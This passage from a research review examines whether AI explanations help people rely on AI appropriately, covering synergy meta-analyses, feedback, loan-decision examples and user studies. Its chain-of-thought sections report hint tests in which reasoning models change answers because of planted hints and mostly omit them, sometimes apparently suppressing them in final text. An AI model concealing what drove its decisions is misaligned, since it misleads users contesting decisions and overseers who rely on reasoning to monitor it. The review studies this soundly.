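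One research team used the same interface and an equally accurate AI for different tasks. In classifying photographs of birds, people alone were right 81% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 90%. In detecting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI again 73%, and the two together 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust the AI. If people had just averaged their own judgement with the AI's, the combination could never have beaten both.

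People therefore seem least able to use explanations when the AI is better than they are, which is when they most need help judging its advice. Expertise does not guarantee good reliance either. In the experiment by Chen and colleagues, experienced tutors often overrode correct advice about how well other tutors had praised their students, and were less accurate overall than people without tutoring experience.

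Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that researchers should focus less on explanations and more on how people and AI divide the work. But their result does not prove that explanations have no effect, because the experiments they compared differed in many other ways and the true effects varied widely. Explanations might help in some conditions and do harm in others, which would leave an average effect close to zero. They say they had too few studies to detect such differences between conditions.

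### Explanations with and without feedback

Outcome feedback after each case may be one of those conditions. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) re-examined the same 74 papers to see whether participants had received it. Only ten papers included groups that had received it. In the typical experiment, people worked through about 30 cases in a single session, with no practice and no way to find out when the AI had been wrong.

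The table shows synergy, which is how much better or worse people with AI did than people alone or AI alone, whichever did better. The ranges are 95% credible intervals. Each has a 95% probability of containing the true value under the researchers' statistical model.

| Experiments | Feedback | Number of results | Synergy (g) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | No | 272 | −0.17 | −0.37 to 0.00 |
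| All | Yes | 98 | 0.12 | −0.28 to 0.34 |
| With explanations | No | 148 | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 |
| With explanations | Yes | 24 | 0.30 | −0.18 to 0.48 |

In experiments with explanations, synergy was clearly negative without feedback and tended to be positive with it. The estimated difference was 0.60, with an interval from 0 to 0.94. In experiments without explanations, feedback made no clear difference. Berger and colleagues conclude that explanations help mainly when people can learn from feedback how reliable the AI is. For example, someone who repeatedly sees the AI misjudge sarcastic reviews can learn to distrust it whenever it highlights praise that the writer did not mean.

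This is plausible, but the evidence is still weak. The interval for explanations with feedback includes zero and rests on only 24 results. None of the experiments varied feedback at random, so those that gave it may also have had easier tasks or clearer explanations. Berger and colleagues repeated their analysis with each of the other characteristics that Vaccaro and colleagues recorded, and the effects kept the same direction. This makes a simple alternative explanation less likely but cannot rule out unrecorded differences.

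Positive synergy in an experiment with both explanations and feedback also does not show that the explanations caused it. Bansal and colleagues told participants the right answer after every case, and people who saw explanations did better than people alone or the AI alone. But people who saw the AI's confidence without an explanation did just as well. The speed-dating experiments by Ahn, Almaatouq and colleagues randomly assigned both feedback and explanations, and the explanations did not make people more accurate.

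The maze studies fit better with the idea of learning. Before the test, participants practised with the AI and found out immediately whether each answer was right, so they had already seen both correct paths and paths that crossed a wall. Vasconcelos and colleagues did not test whether the highlighted paths would have worked without this practice.

Berger and colleagues call for experiments that vary feedback directly and track people from one case to the next. In the three studies for which they had case-by-case data, people learned to follow a more accurate AI only if the cases contained useful clues. They warn that late or unreliable feedback makes learning harder, which limits what loan officers could learn on the job.

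### Which parts of the argument for appropriate trust survive

The argument that explanations lead to appropriate trust had four premises: explanations show the model's actual reasons, readers can tell good reasons from bad, they make the effort to do so, and they then follow or override the model accordingly.

People can see a readable model's actual reasons, but that is not enough to improve their decisions. Seeing exactly how the model calculated its prices made the New York participants worse at noticing when one was absurd. People also don't always need the model's reasons to catch a mistake, since the paths through the mazes helped them do so without coming from any real model. An engineer or auditor who wants to know how a model works still needs faithful explanations, but an easy way to check the model's answer may be more useful to someone who only has to decide whether to accept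 it.

People can tell good reasons from bad when the explanation makes the mistake visible. Almost anyone can see that a path goes through a wall. It is much harder to see that valuing each bathroom at $350,000 is reasonable for most apartments but far too high for a one-bedroom apartment, even though the figure is on the screen.

People sometimes make the effort to read explanations. They take longer when the AI contradicts them, and they catch more mistakes when checking is easy or a right answer pays more. But designers cannot assume that people will study every explanation. Making people think first has so far reduced over-reliance without improving their decisions overall.

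The premise that explanations help people adjust their reliance case by case has the least support. People can already tell right advice from wrong to some extent, as the students' cases show, but explanations have more often increased their agreement with both than helped them tell the two apart. The clearest exception is the large mazes, where the explanation let people check the answer themselves. A lender that wants its officers to catch the model's mistakes should therefore find out which ones an officer could recognise from the file, such as an outdated debt or a missing year of employment, and design the explanation to show them.

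## Explanations written by language models

A lender could use a language model, a neural network trained to continue a text piece by piece, to word its explanations. Such a model can also assess the application itself and then write reasons for its assessment, in fluent sentences suited to an accountant or a first-time borrower. It needs no separate method such as LIME or SHAP to produce them.

The model also chooses which reasons to mention, and nobody has written down a rule that an auditor could use to recompute that choice. Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, observe that language models rarely answer without supporting details. They think this is probably because developers train the models on people's preferences, and people prefer longer responses. The reasons in a refusal letter may therefore depend partly on what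 earlier raters liked to read.

### Explaining the answer or explaining the model

Explaining why an answer is right is different from explaining what led a model to produce it, but text written by a language model can easily seem to do both.

Suppose the lender replaces its formula with a language model, and the model refuses the applicant a loan. It writes that a debt of 12,000 is high for an income of 30,000 and that she has been in her job for only a year. Both facts are correct and are sensible reasons to doubt that she will repay. But suppose her file also contains a loan officer's note predicting a refusal, and the model would have granted the loan without that note. The explanation is then a fair argument for the refusal but a poor account of how the model reached it, because it leaves out the note that changed the decision.

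The officer reviewing the refusal can use the argument without knowing how the model works. The applicant needs to know about the note to contest the decision, and the engineer needs to know about it to repair the model. Kim and colleagues study only arguments for answers, and make no assumption about whether the text describes how the model reached those answers.

*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* describes some systems that answer and then explain, and others that write out their reasoning before they answer. Researchers call reasoning written before the answer a chain of thought, and introduced it mainly because it improved answers to problems with several steps. Reasoning models have extra training in writing long chains of thought. Each new word depends on all the text before it, so written reasoning can affect the answer only if it comes first. But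 the answer also depends directly on the rest of the input, including the officer's note, and nothing forces the model to mention everything that affected its answer.

### How often models mention a decisive hint

Turpin and colleagues demonstrated the problem in 2023, as Young (2026) recounts in *Lie to Me*. They added biasing features to test questions, for example by attributing an answer to an authority. These features changed the models' answers, but the chains of thought did not mention them. Later studies turned this into a standard test:

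1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask again with a hint that points to a different answer, such as a professor's opinion.
3. Keep the cases in which the model switches to the hinted answer, since the hint presumably caused the switch.
4. Count how often the reasoning mentions the hint.

In 2025, Chen and others at Anthropic ran this test with six kinds of hint. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of the cases where the hint had changed its answer, and DeepSeek-R1 did so in 39%. Chains of thought that left out the hint were longer than those that mentioned it, so a longer explanation is not necessarily more complete. When further training led models to exploit hints more often, they mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

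Young repeated the test in 2026 on 12 open-weight reasoning models, using 498 exam questions and 41,832 runs. The share of switched answers whose reasoning acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A model's family and training method predicted this share better than its size did. Models acknowledged 53.9% of the hints that appealed to a user's opinion, but only 35.5% of those that appealed to consistency. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues Are Delivered* (2026) reports that the placement and delivery of a cue also affect faithfulness.

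The figures also depend on the method used to judge whether a text mentions the hint. Young reports that three methods applied to the same 10,276 cases gave rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. The newer DeepSeek model's 89.9% is therefore not directly comparable with DeepSeek-R1's 39%. AI laboratories themselves now report that reasoning text is not a dependable record of what influenced a model.

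People who use these models often see only the final answer and a short justification. In a keyword search, Young found an acknowledgment of the hint in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but in only 28.6% of the final texts. Young suggests that the models systematically suppress mention of the hint. The omission could also be a side effect of shortening, since a brief justification leaves out most of a long chain of thought. Either way, an applicant who received only the final text would usually not learn about the officer's note.

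### What a missing hint proves

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that the hint test fails to distinguish unfaithful explanations from incomplete ones, since any verbal account of a network's computation has to be selective. They ran the test on three fairly small models and found that at least 80% of the explanations for switched answers left out the hint. They also applied two other tests to those explanations.

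The simpler test replaces the whole chain of thought with three dots. If the answer changes, the reasoning contributed to it. The answer changed for more than 20% of the explanations in many of the settings the researchers tried, and for as many as 60% in one. The other test trains the model to forget a single step of the reasoning and checks whether its answer changes. For the smallest model, at least half of the explanations they could test contained a step that changed the answer when forgotten.

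A chain of thought that never mentions a hint can still contribute to the answer, because the hint may influence what the chain of thought says. The officer's note could make the model's chain of thought focus on the applicant's debt, which could then lead to the refusal. Zaman and Srivastava found evidence of such indirect effects.

They also had the models write many explanations of the same answer, and calculated how likely a reader of k explanations would be to find at least one that mentions the hint:

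faithful@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here n is the number of explanations that accompany a switched answer, c is the number of these that mention the hint, and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. If 2 of 10 explanations mention the hint, the chance of seeing it mentioned at least once is 20% with one explanation and 67% with four. When the hint was a professor's opinion, one model reached almost 90% with 16 explanations, while the other two stayed below 50%. When the hint was hidden in metadata or consisted of black squares next to an answer, reading more explanations hardly raised the chance. Zaman and Srivastava conclude that much of what the test counts as unfaithful is only incomplete.

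This measure only weakly supports that conclusion, because the chance rises with k whenever at least one explanation mentions the hint. An applicant also gets only one letter, not 16. A good summary should include the hint, and by most of the criteria people use to select causes, the hint should come first, because it is unusual and the answer would have been different without it. Zaman and Srivastava are right that omitting the hint does not make the rest of the text false, but a reader who never learns of it lacks the most important fact for contesting the answer.

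Other tests cannot simply replace the hint test. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* reports that training a model to do better on one faithfulness test does not consistently improve its results on others. It also cites evidence that making a model forget irrelevant text can change the result of the forgetting test. Developers who only want to monitor a model for dangerous behaviour may not need fully faithful explanations. Young cites an argument by Baker and colleagues that reasoning text can still be informative for this purpose when it does not match the model's computation.

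### Visual puzzles and logic questions

An argument for an answer can help a reader even if the model reached the answer in some other way. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) ran three studies with university students to test whether such an argument helps. They paid the students for each right answer.

In the first study, 27 people solved puzzles by working out the missing panel in a grid of shapes. They first answered alone, and could then change their answer after seeing the AI's answer and again after seeing an explanation. The explanation was either a text by Claude 3.7 Sonnet or a heat map for a network trained on such puzzles.

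| Stage | Accuracy | Confidence (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Before the AI's answer | 37.0% | 3.66 |
| After the AI's answer | 49.8% | 3.61 |
| After the explanation | 48.8% | 3.81 |

Only the AI's answer made people more accurate, and only the explanation made them more confident. Both increases were statistically significant. Cohen and colleagues found no sign that explanations helped more when the AI was wrong, but with 27 participants they could easily have missed such an effect.

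The second study compared forms of support. It divided 100 people into five groups of 20, and each person solved ten puzzles. The researchers chose the puzzles so that the AI was right on six. They measured agreement, the share of the AI's right answers that people accepted, and recovery, the share of its wrong answers that people replaced with the right one. With six right answers out of ten,

accuracy = 0.6 × agreement + 0.4 × recovery

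People without AI solved 24.6% of the puzzles. The four groups with AI solved between 53.5% and 60.5%, with no significant differences among them. Recovery was 16.2% for people who read the language model's text and 37.5% for those who saw the probability the AI gave to each option. Differences in recovery across the groups were not significant (p = .055), and the groups were too small to show whether text makes mistakes harder to notice.

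Cohen and colleagues also calculated how accurate answers would have been under a rule that used the AI's answer when its most probable option was clearly ahead of the second, and the person's answer otherwise. Accuracy would have been 69.5%, higher than any group achieved. They calculated this afterwards from one group's answers, so the rule still needs to be tested with new participants.

In the third study, 80 people answered ten logic questions from the American law school admission test. ChatGPT-5 supplied answers and was again right on six.

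| Support | Agreement | Recovery | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| With text by the language model | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| With text by human experts | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| With probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

Here the language model's text helped people accept the AI's right answers and correct its wrong ones. They were significantly more accurate than every other group, and the only group to do better than the AI alone, which would have scored 60%. Even so, they left more than half of the AI's mistakes uncorrected.

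The probabilities may have done badly because ChatGPT-5 often assigned very high probabilities to wrong answers. The advantage of its text over the experts' is harder to explain. Cohen and colleagues took the expert texts from an earlier experiment by Bansal and colleagues, in which hand-written arguments had not improved accuracy on such questions either. The participants were science and engineering students in Israel, and nobody tested their English, so a clear text may have helped some of them understand the question itself.

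The paper prints the same test statistic for recovery and accuracy, so one of the two is probably a mistake. The puzzles and the logic questions also differed in the models used and the quality of the explanations, as well as in whether they used pictures or words. The current version of the paper concludes only that the best form of support depends on the task, and states that the study cannot isolate the reason.

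### Sources and contradictions

Kim and colleagues showed 308 adults in the United States responses from a fictitious language model to questions people could not work out for themselves, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. The responses varied in whether they were right, whether they included an explanation, and whether they linked to three sources.

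| Response contained | Agreed when it was right | Agreed when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Answer and explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Answer and sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Answer, explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

When answers came without explanations or sources, people accepted wrong ones more often than right ones because the researchers had picked questions that most people get wrong. Explanations increased agreement with both right and wrong answers, while sources increased agreement with right answers and reduced it with wrong ones. Averaged over right and wrong answers, people were correct 44.5% of the time with the answer only, 47.7% with an explanation, 52.6% with sources and 51.5% with both an explanation and sources.

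The sources in this experiment were real and mostly accurate. Kim and colleagues cite studies in which language models gave inaccurate or invented sources, so sources may help people less in everyday use.

Some explanations contradicted themselves. In one, the model answered yes to the question about Brazil but gave the country's population as about 213 million and the continent's as about 430 million. People followed wrong answers less often when the explanation contained a contradiction than when it was consistent or when there was no explanation. This is a promising sign that readers can use flaws in an explanation. But only three of the 12 explanations of wrong answers contained a contradiction, and the researchers did not assign the contradictions at random, so those three questions may have differed from the rest in other ways.

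### Documents next to the explanation

When participants in Kim and colleagues' experiment had links to sources, they opened one in only 22% to 28% of cases. Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) made checking easier in *Show me the evidence* by putting two documents in the same window as the AI's output. Their experiment is the user study in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* that found only a loose link between trust and reliance.

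In the experiment, 208 people saw eight claims, including one that a windmill never generates as much energy as it took to build. A language model judged each claim true or false, and was right about half of them. Participants then chose between using its verdict and doing more research. One group read reasons for the verdict, another read reasons for the model's uncertainty, and a third saw only the verdict and the model's certainty as a percentage.

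Participants used 73.4% of the right verdicts and 35.7% of the wrong ones. The kind of explanation made no significant difference. Participants used 39.5% of the wrong verdicts when they saw reasons for the verdict, 32.1% when they saw reasons for the uncertainty and 35.5% when they saw neither. They named the documents most often as a basis for their decisions, and 64% opened both documents for every claim.

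Warren and colleagues conclude that explanations need not lead to over-reliance when people have the evidence at hand. This is reasonable, but every group had the documents, so the experiment cannot show that the documents prevented over-reliance. The design also limits how much an explanation could add. In early trials, people often read the documents and ignored the AI, so the researchers changed the task and added a time limit to make people pay attention to the AI.

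Participants who saw the documents did not always check carefully either. The researchers had removed the names of the sources, and some participants treated statistics as a sign of reliability.

### The format of the reasoning

Language models can also lay out the same reasoning in different ways. In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) compared six formats for reasoning written by GPT-5 on problems in arithmetic, logic and general knowledge. All six versions of the reasoning for each problem reached the right answer. They then planted a single error in some versions and asked 50 participants to find it.

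| Format | Preferred overall | False alarms | Errors located |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 6% | 12.5% | 60.0% |
| Plain step-by-step reasoning | 22% | 7.7% | 95.5% |
| Most common of several attempts | 0% | 12.5% | 73.2% |
| Plan, then solution | 26% | 19.2% | 57.1% |
| Series of smaller problems | 22% | 20.8% | 90.5% |
| General template, then solution | 14% | 17.4% | 52.2% |

With the most popular format, a plan followed by a solution, people raised many false alarms (reports of errors in correct reasoning) and located little more than half of the actual errors. They did best on both measures with plain step-by-step reasoning, which they also said they would rely on most.

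These differences may be partly due to chance, and Lim and colleagues report no significance tests for them. With 50 participants, the gap between 7.7% and 20.8% is probably the difference between two false alarms and five. Each participant also saw all six versions of the same problem and could have found a planted error by comparing them. The finding that people's favourite format is not the best for checking needs a larger study, though it is consistent with Buçinca and colleagues' experiment, in which participants disliked cognitive forcing.

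### Arguments for and against the same answer

A language model can argue against an answer as easily as for it. An argument against the model's own answer does not describe what produced that answer, but it can still be useful. Srinivasan and Thomason used such arguments to correct for people's trust. Participants solved 30 problems with an AI assistant and reported their trust in it after each one. Some answered science questions, and others were doctors who diagnosed patients from lists of symptoms.

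Both too little and too much trust in the assistant caused errors. The doctors rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses when their trust was low, compared with 40% otherwise. Srinivasan and Thomason therefore gave people reasons for the recommendation when trust was low and reasons against it when trust was high. This reduced inappropriate reliance by up to 38% and improved accuracy by up to 20%. They first simulated the assistant, and later found similar benefits with a real language model.

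One suggested explanation is that the texts make people think more carefully. People may also just shift towards whatever position the text supports, which would help if they had previously leaned too far the other way. The approach is hard to use in practice because it requires knowing how much someone trusts the system. Attempts to infer trust from people's behaviour were not accurate enough, so a lender would have to keep asking its officers how much they trust the system.

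### Does it matter whether readers can check the text?

Many of these results would make sense if explanations helped only readers who can check them against the problem. Explanations improved people's decisions on the logic questions, which contained everything needed to test an argument. They made wrong answers about population figures more convincing, and most people cannot check such figures from memory. Contradictions, which readers can see in the text itself, made people more sceptical.

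The visual puzzles fit this condition less well. The shapes were on the screen, so people could in principle have compared them with the text. Cohen and colleagues suggest that translating words back into shapes takes mental effort, which agrees with the maze experiments, where the effort of checking mattered. But if we call a text hard to check whenever it fails to help, the condition explains nothing. To avoid this, researchers would have to measure how long checking takes before they look at people's decisions.

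Being able to check an explanation is not enough to make it helpful. Readers could check the expert texts on the logic questions in the same way, but those texts helped much less. In Lim and colleagues' experiment, readers located between 52% and 96% of the planted errors, depending on how the model had laid out its reasoning.

People may rely on a fluent explanation instead of checking for themselves. In Warren and colleagues' experiment, 83% of people without a written explanation opened all the documents, compared with 55% and 57% in the groups that had one. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, adding an explanation to the sources raised agreement with wrong answers from 68.2% to 76.9%. The readers could still have checked, but the explanation may have made checking seem unnecessary.

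An experiment could test whether explanations help only when people can check them. Half the participants would have the relevant documents and half would not. Within each half, some would see an answer with an explanation and others only the answer, and the texts would be the same in both halves. If checking is what matters, the explanation should improve people's judgement only in the half with documents, and most of all among those who open them.

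The loan officer could read the model's explanation alongside every document and still not learn that a colleague's note had determined the outcome. An engineer would have to delete the note and run the model again to find that out.
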